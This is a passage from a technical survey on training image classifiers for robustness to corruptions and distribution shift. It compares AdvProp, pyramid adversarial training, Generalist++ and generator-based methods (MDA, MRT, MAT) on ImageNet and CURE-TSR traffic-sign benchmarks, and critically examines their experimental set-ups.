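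Some of AugMix's lead may come from training on picture operations that resemble the test corruptions. Hendrycks and colleagues removed the operations that overlap with those corruptions, such as changes in contrast and brightness, but Rusak and colleagues note that posterising still looks rather like JPEG compression. Adversarial training does not require a list of operations, which would be an advantage for kinds of data that have no good list. Such lists exist and work well for photographs, so adversarial training is better regarded as a supplement in that case.

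### Tuning on the test corruptions

Whether the method helps depends on the radius, which Kireev and colleagues chose by accuracy on the same 15 corruptions that they report. Other work on this benchmark had done the same, but tuning on the test corruptions conflicts with the benchmark's purpose of testing models under unfamiliar conditions.

They therefore repeated the selection with four spare corruptions from the same benchmark: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and colour saturation. On CIFAR-10, the radius stayed the same for each of the three forms of adversarial training. On ImageNet-100, only the l-infinity radius changed, and its test accuracy stayed at 47.7%. These results address the concern that they had fitted the radius to quirks of the 15 test corruptions. The results are weaker evidence about conditions in general because, as Kireev and colleagues acknowledge, speckle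 noise and Gaussian blur closely resemble corruptions in the test. If the spare set had consisted of fog and low contrast, they would have selected a radius of zero.

Results on other shifts support this caution. On ImageNet-R's paintings, toys and embroidery, the standard and l-2 models were both 33.2% accurate, and RLAT was 33.1% accurate. On ImageNet-A, which contains natural photographs selected because classifiers fail on them, RLAT's accuracy was 6.3% against 5.9%. Kireev and colleagues had tuned these models for corruptions and suggest that tuning for each shift would improve the figures, but a developer would need examples of the shift to do that.

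### Averaging clean and adversarial models

More recent work has looked for better ways to keep clean accuracy at the large radii needed to resist attackers. *Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) trains several copies of a network separately and uses a running average of their parameters as the final model. In the three-copy version, one copy trains on clean pictures, one on l-infinity attacks of radius 8/255, and one on l-2 attacks of radius 128/255. After 75 of the 120 epochs (passes through the training data), the method copies the average back into all three networks every few epochs to keep them from drifting apart.

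On CIFAR-10-C, a ResNet-18 with ordinary adversarial training at 8/255 scored 75.20%, and the three-copy average scored 77.76%. Clean accuracy rose from 84.32% to 88.03%. A larger network gained more on the corruptions, from 74.83% to 79.64%. The final model is no bigger than a normal one, but producing it requires training three networks.

These numbers can't be compared directly with Kireev and colleagues'. Wang and colleagues describe theirs as accuracy at the highest severity only, yet their baseline of 75.20% is higher than the 73.8% that Kireev and colleagues measured at the same radius over all five severities. The two set-ups must therefore differ in other ways. Wang and colleagues also give no result for standard training, so it is unclear whether their method is better than no adversarial training.

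Comparisons within their experiment are more useful. With the ResNet-18, averaging just one clean copy and one l-infinity copy reached 77.67%, so the l-2 copy added less than a tenth of a point. Replacing the clean copy with the l-2 copy gave 76.41%, which kept about half of the gain over ordinary adversarial training. Averaging therefore helps somewhat even without a clean copy, and training one copy on clean images roughly doubles the gain. This fits Kireev and colleagues' finding that training at 8/255 loses too much clean accuracy.

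## Perturbing ImageNet pictures at several scales

Wang and colleagues recovered clean accuracy by averaging several networks. Another way is to train one network on clean and adversarial pictures together, so that the adversarial ones act as a demanding form of data augmentation. The aim is higher accuracy on clean and shifted data, with no promise of resisting an attacker. The objective adds the standard loss to the worst-case loss:

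minimise over θ: average of [ L(θ, x, y) + λ · maximum over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where λ sets the weight of the adversarial pictures. Researchers had tried this sum on ImageNet before 2019, and clean accuracy generally fell.

### AdvProp and its two sets of statistics

Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, blamed batch normalisation, a step that most convolutional image classifiers of the time repeated throughout the network. It rescales each feature z using that feature's mean μ and standard deviation σ over the current batch:

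z′ = γ · (z − μ)/σ + β

The network learns γ and β, and at test time it uses running averages of μ and σ from training. If a feature averages 2 on clean pictures and 4 on adversarial ones, an evenly mixed batch has a mean of 3. The network then normalizes clean pictures with the wrong statistics at test time.

Their method, AdvProp, gives the network a second, auxiliary set of batch-normalisation layers. Each update runs as follows:

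1. Run PGD on the batch, using the auxiliary layers, to produce an adversarial copy of every picture.
2. Pass the clean pictures through the main normalisation layers and the adversarial copies through the auxiliary ones. Both groups share all other layers.
3. Add the two losses and update the parameters.

After training, the developer discards the auxiliary layers, so the final model runs exactly as fast as a standard one.

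With a radius of 4/255 and five PGD steps, ordinary adversarial training lowered ResNet-50's clean accuracy by 3.2 points, while AdvProp raised it by 0.4. AdvProp also raised the clean accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, a much stronger convolutional network, from 84.5% to 85.2% and lowered its mCE (the scaled error on ImageNet-C) from 59.4 to 52.9. In Kireev and colleagues' experiments, AdvProp was also the variant that kept its accuracy on fog.

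The split doesn't fully explain the results, because EfficientNet-B7 still reached 85.1% on clean pictures when both groups shared one set of layers, though its mCE was then 56.0. Xie and colleagues attribute this accuracy to the larger network and to their small radius, since earlier failures had used 16/255. Their smallest network, EfficientNet-B0, did best at 1/255. When they dropped the projection step, so that perturbations could leave the ball, EfficientNet-B7 scored 85.3%. Finding the exact worst case inside the ball therefore seems to matter little for this purpose.

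AdvProp does not carry over to the vision transformer (ViT) because a ViT has no batch statistics to split. A ViT cuts a picture into square patches and lets each patch's features influence those of the others. It normalises each patch's features separately, without using the rest of the batch.

### Large changes for blocks, small ones for pixels

Herrmann, Sargent and colleagues (2021), in *Pyramid Adversarial Training Improves ViT Performance*, changed the perturbations instead. A pixel attack with a large budget can erase the object in a picture, whereas a change of brightness can move the picture just as far and leave the object easy to recognise. Pyramid adversarial training therefore permits large changes only when they are uniform across a block of pixels:

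x_adv = clip[ x + Σₛ mₛ · clip_ε(δₛ) ]

Here s is the width of a block, and δₛ holds one number per colour for every s-by-s block. The inner clip keeps each of those numbers between −ε and ε, the multiplier mₛ then enlarges it, and the outer clip keeps the finished picture within the valid range. With ε at 6/255, the default settings give these limits:

| Block width | Multiplier | Largest change | Blocks in a 224 × 224 picture |
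|---|---|---|---|
| 32 pixels | 20 | 120/255 | 49 |
| 16 pixels | 10 | 60/255 | 196 |
| 1 pixel | 1 | 6/255 | 50,176 |

The three changes add up, so a pixel value can shift by up to 186 of its 255 levels. But within any 16-pixel block, the changes to two pixels can differ by at most 12 levels, which leaves most of the detail intact.

This set includes some fog. The light fog considered earlier, 30% grey at level 230, turns level x into 0.7x + 69, a change of 69 − 0.3x. In a block whose levels span 40 or less, that change varies by at most 12 levels, and the pyramid can reproduce it exactly. If a block contains both a dark post at level 50 and bright sky at level 200, fog raises the post by 54 levels and the sky by 9, and the pyramid can't reproduce both changes.

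### Random labels and matched dropout

Two further changes made the method work on ViTs. When Herrmann and colleagues searched for perturbations that raised the loss on the true label, the network did better on the attacked pictures than on clean ones. This is called label leaking. The search uses the true label, so the perturbation carries traces of it, which the network learns to use. Herrmann and colleagues therefore pick a label at random and search for the perturbation that pushes the network towards predicting it. This is not strictly the inner maximisation in the formula, because the perturbation that most raises the probability of "toaster" may not be the one that most raises the loss on the true label, "goldfish".

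The other change, matched dropout, concerns two methods that discourage a network from depending on any single part of itself. Dropout sets randomly chosen values inside the network to zero during training, and stochastic depth skips randomly chosen layers. Adversarial training usually switches both off for the adversarial pictures, so the clean pictures update a random part of the network while the adversarial ones update all of it. Because the developer later uses the whole network, the adversarial pictures gain too much influence over it. Matched dropout draws one random configuration and uses it for the search for the perturbation, the clean pass and the adversarial pass.

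Without matching, pyramid training reached only 79.43% on clean pictures and an mCE of 54.70, both worse than no adversarial training. With matching, it reached 81.71% and 44.99. But the unmatched version did better on ImageNet-R, at 52.34% against 47.66%, and on sketches. Herrmann and colleagues' record scores at the time, an mCE of 41.42 and 53.92% on ImageNet-R, come from settings they chose separately for each test set. The two scores probably belong to different models, and a developer who doesn't know which shift to expect could not choose settings this way.

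### What the search adds

The main comparison uses ViT-B/16, a model with 86 million parameters and 16-pixel patches. All five versions below include the same random picture operations as data augmentation. The random versions add noise with the same structure as the attacks but do no search. Figures are accuracy in per cent, except for mCE:

| Training | ImageNet | ImageNet-C (mCE) | ObjectNet | ImageNet-R |
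|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 79.92 | 52.46 | 29.30 | 38.24 |
| Random pixel noise | 79.72 | 52.83 | 28.72 | 39.01 |
| Random pyramid noise | 80.06 | 52.49 | 29.41 | 39.78 |
| Pixel attack | 80.42 | 47.68 | 30.11 | 45.39 |
| Pyramid attack | 81.71 | 44.99 | 32.92 | 47.66 |

Random pyramid noise hardly helps, except on ImageNet-R, where it adds a point and a half. Replacing the random noise with a search adds 1.65 points on clean pictures, 3.5 on ObjectNet and 7.9 on ImageNet-R, and lowers mCE by 7.5. These results suggest that nearly all the benefit comes from the search, unlike in the CIFAR-10 experiments, where well-applied Gaussian noise did as well as adversarial training. Training on a specific corruption without a search has the same limit in ViTs as in older networks. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that the benefit of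 fine-tuning on Gaussian blur did not transfer to other families of corruption.

Coarse and fine perturbations help in different ways. An attack that used only 16-pixel blocks achieved most of the full gain in clean accuracy, reaching 81.20%, but its mCE was still 50.30. Adding single-pixel changes lowered the mCE to 45.27. Adding 32-pixel blocks then helped very little, and a fourth level brought no clear improvement.

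Some of the pyramid model's gain under shift could come from better classification in general. One check is to compare it with the standard model fine-tuned on pictures 384 pixels wide, which has a similar clean accuracy (81.44%, against 81.71% for the pyramid model). The check is imperfect because larger pictures also show more detail. The fine-tuned standard model scores only 38.15% on ImageNet-R, so the pyramid model's advantage on paintings and toys is not a by-product of clean accuracy. But it beats the pyramid model on ObjectNet, with 35.59%, so the change of resolution helped more than the adversarial search on photographs of ordinary objects in people's homes. Pyramid training followed by the same fine-tuning reached 39.79% on ObjectNet.

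More data and higher resolution raised accuracy much more than pyramid training did. Herrmann and colleagues also pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a larger dataset with about 21,000 classes, and fine-tuned on pictures 512 pixels wide. Standard training then gave 46.68% on ObjectNet, 17 points above the original baseline. Pyramid training during pretraining raised this to 49.39% and increased clean accuracy from 84.42% to 85.35%. On ImageNet-C, however, pyramid training lowered the mCE from 46.69 to 40.85, about as large an improvement as the data and resolution had brought.

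The difference between the two attacks also depends on the network. On MLP-Mixer, a patch-based network without attention, the pixel attack lowered clean accuracy from 78.27% to 77.17%, while the pyramid attack raised it to 79.29%. On ResNet-50 with AdvProp's split normalisation, the two attacks gave results within 0.2 points of each other on clean pictures and on ImageNet-C.

### Seven times the cost

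Training on clean pictures as well as adversarial ones adds one more pass per picture to ordinary adversarial training. For a search of K steps, Mei, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Fast AdvProp*, put the total at K + 2 times the computation of standard training, or seven times for the usual five steps. Herrmann and colleagues report that longer standard training doesn't improve ViT-B/16, so using the extra computation for standard training would not give the same result.

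AdvProp only helps developers who have computation to spare. When Mei and colleagues cut it from 105 epochs to 15 to match the computation used in standard training, ResNet-50's clean accuracy fell from 77.0% to 66.8%, compared with 76.2% for standard training. Their version needs less computation because it makes adversarial copies of only a small share of the pictures, uses a single step, and reuses the gradients from that step to update the network. With the same computation as standard training, it reached 76.5% clean accuracy and kept about a third of AdvProp's gain on ImageNet-C. However, it depends on batch normalisation, so it doesn't suit ViTs.

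For ViTs, Chiang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Pyramid Adversarial Training for Improved ViT Performance*, proposed a single perturbation for the whole dataset. This moves the maximum outside the average:

minimise over θ: maximum over δ of the average of [ L(θ, x, y) + λ · L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The shared pattern δ keeps the pyramid structure. The backward pass used to update the network also computes the gradient for δ, so training can update δ once per batch with almost no extra computation. Training still has to process a clean and a perturbed copy of each picture, which doubles the computation of standard training. On eight Nvidia A100 processors, training took 26.6 hours, 70% less than with the five-step pyramid.

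Their main experiments use ViT-S/16, a smaller transformer, with strong data augmentation:

| Training | Hours | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet-C error | ImageNet-R accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12.7 | 79.84 | 42.18 | 33.65 |
| Pyramid, 1 step | 36.5 | 79.46 | 40.39 | 35.34 |
| Pyramid, 3 steps | 61.8 | 80.19 | 38.91 | 37.75 |
| Pyramid, 5 steps | 88.9 | 80.10 | 38.84 | 38.63 |
| Shared pattern, ε = 8/255 | 26.6 | 80.28 | 41.02 | 35.45 |
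| Shared pattern, ε = 12/255 | 26.6 | 80.04 | 40.37 | 37.05 |

The ImageNet-C figures that Chiang and colleagues label mCE appear to be plain error rates. A standard ResNet-50 has an mCE of about 77 and gets about 61% of the corrupted pictures wrong. By the same ratio, Herrmann and colleagues' baseline mCE of 52.46 would be an error rate of about 42%, and this table shows that rate for a network of equal clean accuracy. Mei and colleagues' ImageNet-C figures also appear to be plain error rates.

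On clean pictures, the shared pattern performs about as well as the full five-step method. Its lead of 0.18 points is about the size of the sampling error for 80% accuracy on 50,000 pictures. Under distribution shift, it achieves only about a third of the five-step gain on both ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R at 8/255. At 12/255, it achieves about half the gain on ImageNet-C and two thirds on ImageNet-R, which is reasonable given that it takes less than a third of the training time.

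The original method, five-step pyramid training, gained 0.26 points of clean accuracy here, compared with 1.79 in Herrmann and colleagues' experiment, although the two baselines had almost the same clean accuracy. The network is smaller and the training recipe differs, so this isn't an exact replication. Augmentation seems to explain part of the difference. With only crops and flips, the standard model scored 72.90%, and the pyramid attack added 1.28 points with five steps and 1.90 with four. Good augmentation may therefore already provide much of the clean gain. The gains on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R held up better.

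It remains unclear why either version works. The shared pattern raises the network's error far less than the individual perturbations do, so the clean gain doesn't require a strong attack. It does require the pyramid structure, because a shared pattern without it slightly lowered clean accuracy at every radius that Chiang and colleagues report. They also checked whether training settles in a flatter region of the loss, a common explanation for better generalisation. The individual perturbations led to a sharper region than standard training, and the shared pattern made no visible difference.

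### Against the models of 2025 and 2026

Models trained on far more images have since beaten these scores. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a family of Meta vision transformers trained on about 1.7 billion images without labels. To test them, the researchers froze each network and trained a linear classifier on top with ImageNet's labels. The largest, with 7 billion parameters, scored 88.4% on ImageNet, 79.0% on ObjectNet and 91.1% on ImageNet-R. Its ImageNet-C score was 19.6. If this is a plain error rate, it corresponds to an mCE of about 25, still far below the pyramid model's 44.99.

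Size alone does not account for the difference. The family includes a ViT-B, the size that Herrmann and colleagues used, and both groups tested theirs on pictures 512 pixels wide. ImageNet-ReaL is the ImageNet validation set with corrected labels:

| ViT-B model | ImageNet-ReaL | ObjectNet | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-21K, standard | 88.74 | 46.68 | 51.26 |
| ImageNet-21K, pyramid | 89.43 | 49.39 | 56.15 |
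| DINOv3 | 89.3 | 64.1 | 76.7 |

The pyramid model and DINOv3 are equally accurate on clean pictures, but DINOv3 is about 15 points better on ObjectNet and 20 on ImageNet-R. DINOv3's ViT-B learned partly by imitating the 7-billion-parameter model, so the advantage comes from a large teacher as well as more data. *CanViT* (2026) independently trained linear classifiers on the five smaller DINOv3 transformers and matched or exceeded Meta's published ImageNet-ReaL figures.

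*Perception Encoder* (2025) provides an even clearer case. It describes models trained on 5.4 billion pictures with accompanying text. The smallest model classifies a picture by comparing it with written class names, without training on ImageNet's labels. At 224 pixels, it scored 78.4% on ImageNet, below the pyramid model, but 88.7% on ImageNet-R and 71.9% on ObjectNet. This ObjectNet test used only the 113 classes the dataset shares with ImageNet, which may make it easier than Herrmann and colleagues' version. With all 313 ObjectNet classes, the model scored 58.3%, still well above 32.92%.

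Broad pretraining does not remove every weakness. In *Stranger Things* (2026), a linear classifier on DINOv3's ViT-B was 23.9 points less accurate when objects appeared without their usual neighbours than when they appeared in typical scenes. Training the classifier on pictures with pasted-in objects, without adversarial search, cut the gap to 6.0 points.

Developers can also apply adversarial training to large pretrained models. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) connected AdvXL, a family of image encoders adversarially trained at large scale, to a language model that captions pictures and answers questions about them. As common corruptions went from mildest to most severe, models with these encoders lost a smaller percentage of their score than models with other encoders designed for robustness. A model that already did badly under mild corruption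 could still look robust by this measure.

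## Learning what snow and rain do to traffic signs

Pixel balls and pyramids both define the perturbation set by arithmetic on pixel values, so the set includes real weather only by chance. In *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020) instead use pictures of the weather to define the set. They train one network to add snow to a clear picture, then train a classifier on the most damaging snow that this network can produce.

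The first network is a model of natural variation, written G(x, δ). It turns the picture x into the same scene under another condition, and δ controls the details, such as how heavily it snows. The training objective has G where the usual one has x + δ:

minimise over θ: average of [ maximum over δ in Δ of L(θ, G(x, δ), y) ]

Here Δ is the set of values that δ may take. Ordinary adversarial training is the special case in which G(x, δ) = x + δ and Δ is a ball.

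For some changes, G has a known formula. Rotating a picture takes one number, the angle, and changing the background colour behind a handwritten digit takes three. No formula turns a sunny street into a snowy one, so G has to be learned from data. The learned versions use between two and eight numbers for δ, whereas a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. The search therefore covers far fewer directions than a pixel attack, but it can make much larger changes along them.

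### Snow without matching pairs

The ideal training data would show each street twice from the same spot, once with snow and once without, but such pairs are rare. *Multimodal Unsupervised Image-to-Image Translation* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2018) describes MUNIT, a method that needs only a set of clear pictures and a separate set of snowy ones, without pairs or labels.

MUNIT assumes that two codes, or lists of numbers, can describe any picture. The content code holds the layout of the scene, which clear and snowy pictures have in common. The style code holds the way the scene looks, including the weather. Each set of pictures has its own encoder, which splits a picture into the two codes, and its own decoder, which turns two codes back into a picture. Adding snow then takes three steps:

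1. Run the clear picture through the clear encoder and keep only the content code.
2. Choose a style code δ, for example at random.
3. Run the content code and δ through the snowy decoder. The output is G(x, δ).

Training adjusts the encoders and decoders to reduce three kinds of loss together:

- Encoding a picture and decoding it again should return the same picture. Robey and colleagues give this loss ten times the weight of the others.
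- Decoding a content code with a random style code, and then encoding the result, should return both codes. If the snow wiped out the shape of the sign, the content code would not come back. If the decoder ignored δ, the style code would not.
- Generated snow should look like the snow in the data. A further network, the discriminator, learns to tell generated pictures from those in the snowy set, and the decoder learns to produce pictures that the discriminator gets wrong.

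None of these losses uses the sign's label, so a generated picture could be missing the arrow on a "no left turn" sign and still carry the label "no left turn". Robey and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees a faithful generator. They also tested how much the generator's quality matters, using photographs of house numbers and a generator that raises contrast. After ten training steps, the generator produced random noise, and a classifier trained with it did about as well as one with standard training. Training the generator for longer, up to 4,000 steps, made the classifiers more accurate.

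### Three ways to choose δ

With G fixed, the classifier's training can begin. Robey and colleagues propose three ways to choose δ:

- Model-based data augmentation (MDA) draws δ at random, without a search.
- Model-based robust training (MRT) draws δ at random k times and keeps the draw with the highest loss.
- Model-based adversarial training (MAT) runs projected gradient descent on δ. It computes the gradient of the loss through both the classifier and the generator, and takes k steps.

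All three also train on the clear picture. Suppose a batch contains one stop sign and one yield sign, with these invented losses:

| Version of the picture | Stop sign | Yield sign | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| First random snow | 0.4 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Second random snow | 1.6 | 0.3 | 1.9 |
| Third random snow | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| Snow from gradient search | 1.8 | 1.4 | 3.2 |

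MDA with three draws uses all the random versions, so the update reduces a total loss of 0.3 + 1.5 + 1.9 + 1.6 = 5.3. MRT keeps only the second set of draws, for a total of 0.3 + 1.9 = 2.2. MAT does not use the random draws, and its total loss is 0.3 + 3.2 = 3.5.

MRT has kept the easiest snow for the yield sign because the published procedure compares total losses for the whole batch. This weakens the search a great deal with larger batches. Suppose a picture's loss varies from draw to draw with standard deviation s. The average loss over a batch of 64 pictures, the size used for traffic signs, has a standard deviation of only s/8. The worst of ten such averages is typically about 1.5 of these smaller deviations above the mean, or roughly 0.2s. Choosing the worst of ten separately for each picture would raise the average loss by about 1.5s. MRT as published is therefore fairly close to random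 augmentation.

An experiment on house numbers under changed brightness fits this. With k = 1, MRT and MDA are the same procedure, so the difference between their accuracies, 81.2% and 81.7%, gives some idea of how much results vary by chance. Twenty draws raised MRT's accuracy only to 83.2%. MAT's accuracy fell from 81.9% with one gradient step to 75.7% with ten.

### From mild snow to severe snow

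The main test uses CURE-TSR, a collection of more than two million pictures of 14 kinds of traffic sign. Temel, Kwon and colleagues (2017) built it from video of Belgian streets and a simulated city. They used film-effects software to add 12 conditions, such as rain, haze and a dirty lens, and then cut out the signs. When they added 3,080 altered pictures, made from only 20 originals of each sign, to a classifier's training data, average accuracy fell by 0.45%. A learned generator can add new snow to every training picture, so it does not depend on so few originals.

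Each condition comes at five levels of severity, which Temel, Chen and AlRegib set by eye (*Traffic Sign Detection under Challenging Conditions*, 2019). Level 1 leaves signs as visible as before, level 2 begins to affect small and distant signs, and level 5 makes such signs nearly impossible to see. The snow consists of a white glow and up to 140,000 simulated flakes.

Robey and colleagues trained G on unlabelled pictures at level 0 (clear) and level 2, and then trained a classifier with MRT on labelled clear pictures. The classifiers with standard training and PGD also received labelled level-2 pictures, which gave them more information than MRT had. At level 5, which none of the methods had seen, the accuracies in per cent were:

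| Condition | Standard | PGD | MRT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 60.9 | 61.8 | 70.7 |
| Haze | 47.5 | 53.4 | 70.1 |
| Lost colour | 78.8 | 64.9 | 89.4 |
| Rain | 66.9 | 60.5 | 74.8 |

MRT led the better of the other two by 8 to 17 points. At level 3, its lead was under 3 points, except on rain, where it was already 8. Learning from mild weather therefore helped most in much worse weather.

Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, his doctoral dissertation, reports another version of this test. Every method trained on the same pictures, at levels 0 and 1, and the comparison included all three ways of choosing δ. At level 5 the accuracies were:

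| Condition | Standard | PGD | MDA | MRT | MAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 52.8 | 56.1 | 68.5 | 68.4 | 58.3 |
| Haze | 51.2 | 51.1 | 62.5 | 60.4 | 47.0 |
| Lost colour | 69.5 | 74.3 | 81.0 | 80.6 | 69.7 |
| Shadow | 76.4 | 73.6 | 80.6 | 79.5 | 76.0 |
| Rain | 80.4 | 81.3 | 79.8 | 81.6 | 63.3 |

The large gain on snow remains in this version, but the gain on rain disappears. The standard network scored 80.4% on severe rain in this version and 66.9% in the other, although it had trained on heavier rain in the other. That difference of over 13 points is larger than MRT's lead on rain, so the rain result depends at least as much on the set-up as on the method.

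Training on random draws worked about as well as training on the worst of ten, while gradient search did much worse and fell below standard training on haze and rain. Robey suggests that gradient search explores only the neighbourhood of its starting point, whereas random draws cover the whole of Δ. A classifier trained on only one kind of difficult snow may learn less than one trained on many ordinary kinds. In the pyramid experiments on ImageNet, by contrast, nearly all the benefit came from the search. One likely reason is that a random pixel change is rarely harmful, whereas almost any output of a good snow generator looks like snow.

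### Real differences in light

Robey and colleagues also tested a change found in real photographs rather than one added by software. They sorted photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset by average brightness, then trained classifiers on the dark ones and tested them on the bright ones. They trained the generator on unlabelled examples of both. Standard training gave 30.5% accuracy and PGD 36.2%, while MRT reached 70.9%, MDA 69.5% and MAT 52.2%.

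They ran the same test on GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs. When brightness varied, MAT, which uses gradient search, came first with 64.8%, compared with 50.4% for MRT, 48.3% for MDA and 40.3% for standard training. When contrast varied instead, the order changed again, with MDA at 69.4% and MAT at 55.1%. All three methods beat standard training in both tests, but it is hard to predict which will do best.

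These tests are easier in one respect than the test on severe snow. The generator was trained on unlabelled pictures of the same condition as in the test, so the classifier was not tested on anything more extreme.

### Two conditions at once, and new datasets

A developer may have pictures of bright scenes and pictures of foggy scenes but none of scenes that are both. Two generators can fill the gap if one runs after the other:

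G(x, δ) = G₁(G₂(x, δ), δ)

Robey and colleagues trained the generators separately, combined them this way, and tested classifiers on pictures with both changes. MDA with three draws gave these accuracies:

| Data | Combined change | Standard | MDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | Brighter, more contrast | 54.9 | 67.2 |
| ImageNet | Brighter, less contrast | 13.6 | 49.9 |
| ImageNet | Brighter, snow | 53.3 | 58.3 |
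| ImageNet | Brighter, fog | 50.3 | 58.8 |
| ImageNet | Less contrast, fog | 8.4 | 23.2 |

Every combination improved, though 23.2% is still too low to be useful. The two generators share one δ, so the search cannot vary fog and brightness independently, for example to try light fog in a very bright scene or heavy fog in a dim one.

A generator can also work on a dataset it was not trained on. Robey and colleagues trained a generator on the German signs to change brightness, then used it to train a classifier on daylight pictures from CURE-TSR. On darkened CURE-TSR pictures, accuracy rose from 47.6% with standard training to 73.0% with MRT, compared with 43.6% for PGD. Robey's dissertation reports the same 73.0% for MRT with a single draw and 71.4% with ten. A single draw amounts to random augmentation with a good generator, so searching over more draws did not improve accuracy in this test.

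Snow transferred less well. MDA raised accuracy on snowy CURE-TSR signs from 52.0% to 62.2% with a generator that had learned snow from ImageNet pictures, and to 74.5% with one trained on CURE-TSR's own snow. The ImageNet generator gave a little under half of the larger gain, which could still help a developer who has no snowy pictures of the signs.

### A baseline below chance

The largest pictures in the 2020 experiments come from ImageNet. Robey and colleagues trained a separate generator for each of five corruptions, using ten ImageNet classes and their corrupted versions from ImageNet-C. They then trained ResNet-50 classifiers on 50 other classes and compared MDA with standard training and AugMix, the method that blends random picture operations. The accuracies in per cent were:

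| Corruption | Standard | AugMix | MDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 20.9 | 1.1 | 31.1 |
| Low contrast | 41.1 | 0.7 | 50.0 |
| Brightness | 26.9 | 0.6 | 53.0 |
| Fog | 8.7 | 29.1 | 24.6 |
| Frost | 16.3 | 29.5 | 36.0 |

On three of the five corruptions, AugMix scored below the 2% expected from random guessing among 50 classes. Its top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as right if the correct class is among the five it ranks most likely, was also below the 10% expected from guessing. Robey and colleagues report only that its accuracy plummets, but brightening a picture does not make a useful classifier worse than guessing. The most likely explanation is a fault in the experiment, such as a mismatch between the training and test labels, so those three rows are not evidence against AugMix.

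AugMix worked on two of the corruptions, beating MDA by 4.5 points on fog and losing by 6.5 on frost. MDA had an advantage because its generator had learned from the same corruption used in the test, which the ImageNet-C paper discourages, while AugMix needs no examples of either. The comparison with standard training is more informative, because it shows that MDA gains 9 to 26 points when a developer knows which condition to expect and has some pictures of it.

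### The re-examination at MIT Lincoln Laboratory

In *From Snow to Rain*, Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2026) tested the three methods again on CURE-TSR at a research laboratory that works for the US Department of Defense. They trained on 19,610 clear pictures and tested on 3,334 pictures at each level of snow and rain. They ran each method five times with different random seeds and measured accuracy and calibration error. The generators produced weather at either level 2 or level 5. MRT used ten draws and MAT used ten gradient steps.

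On the most severe rain, average accuracy was:

| Training | Severity of generated rain | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | none | 57.9 |
| PGD, radius 8/255 | none | 54.0 |
| AugMix | none | 29.7 |
| MDA | level 5 | 59.2 |
| MRT | level 5 | 59.5 |
| MAT | level 5 | 62.8 |
| MDA | level 2 | 66.1 |
| MAT | level 2 | 70.2 |

With generated rain at level 5, MDA and MRT were less than two points more accurate than standard training, so most of their benefit was in calibration. Calibration error was over 30% for the standard and PGD networks and between 20% and 22% for all three model-based methods. An error of 20% is still large, because a classifier with 80% confidence that is right about 60% of the time would give a driver or a braking system too little reason to be cautious.

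Surprisingly, training on milder rain gave better results on severe rain, and Martínez-Martínez and colleagues do not explain why. Perhaps severe rain hides so much of a small sign that the generator can't preserve what is left, so the classifier learns from pictures whose labels no longer match anything visible. Snow showed the opposite pattern. For some methods, training at level 5 gave results two to three points better than training at level 2. A developer without severe examples to test on would not know which level to train at.

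On the most severe snow, MDA, MRT and MAT scored 76.1%, 76.2% and 75.8%, while standard training and PGD both scored below 70% and AugMix scored about 55%. The choice of method made little difference in mild snow. At level 2, PGD scored 96.6%, and a hybrid that starts gradient search from the worst of ten random draws scored 97.2%. The hybrids required more computation than MAT and did not beat it in severe weather.

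AugMix again did badly, and the comparison is again doubtful. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues left out its consistency loss and trained on the sum of the ordinary losses instead. It isn't clear that this alone could explain why AugMix scored 28 points below standard training in rain. They also mention earlier experiments with brightness and contrast, in which AugMix matched or beat the model-based methods on accuracy.

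### Random draws or gradient search

A single random draw needs one pass through the generator for each picture, while ten gradient steps need ten forward and backward passes through both the generator and the classifier. MAT had the longest measured training time, followed by MRT, MDA, PGD and standard training. Training the generator takes additional time, but one generator can be used for several classifiers. All the methods produce classifiers of the same size and speed.

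To see whether the extra computation is worthwhile, Martínez-Martínez and colleagues compared the best version of MDA with the best version of MAT at level 5. They used Welch's t-test, which checks whether two averages differ by more than chance would explain, on accuracy and calibration error in both snow and rain. Of the four tests, only the one for accuracy in rain found a significant difference, with 66.1% for MDA and 70.2% for MAT (p = 0.016). A strict correction for running four tests would lower the usual threshold from 0.05 to 0.0125, and this result would narrowly miss it.

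The other three tests do not all show that the methods are equal. For accuracy in snow, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1.3 to 1.9 points, which rules out a large difference. For calibration in rain, it runs from −2.2 to 5.4 points, so five runs may have been too few to detect a sizeable advantage for MAT. Still, random draws achieved the whole gain in snow and about two thirds of it in rain. Since gradient search also did badly in several of Robey's experiments, a developer would do well to start with random draws and try MAT only if there is computing time to spare.

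### Small signs and artificial weather

Both research groups shrank the signs to 32 by 32 pixels and used a classifier with only two convolutional and two fully connected layers. At that size, a few snowflakes can cover the digit that separates one speed limit from another. Robey's dissertation compares four small networks on dark house numbers, and random draws beat standard training by more than 20 points with all four. These networks have at most three convolutional layers, so the comparison is weak evidence about the large pretrained models now in use. Only the tests on ImageNet pictures used a much larger classifier, ResNet-50.

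The results may also overstate how well the generators work. Film-effects software made all the snow and rain in CURE-TSR, and a network can probably imitate one software effect more easily than the variety of real storms. Snow is the hardest condition to compare with real images, because Temel, Chen and AlRegib found all their conditions except snow in earlier datasets of real traffic scenes.

CURE-TSR images are already cropped to the sign, whereas a car has to find the sign first. When Temel, Chen and AlRegib tested two sign detectors on full video frames, severe conditions reduced recall, the share of signs the detectors found, by 68% on average. A better classifier cannot recognize a sign that the detector has missed. *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (2026), which introduces the TS-1M dataset, also cautions that high benchmark accuracy may not carry over to real driving.

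## Worst cases over named attributes and over shifted distributions

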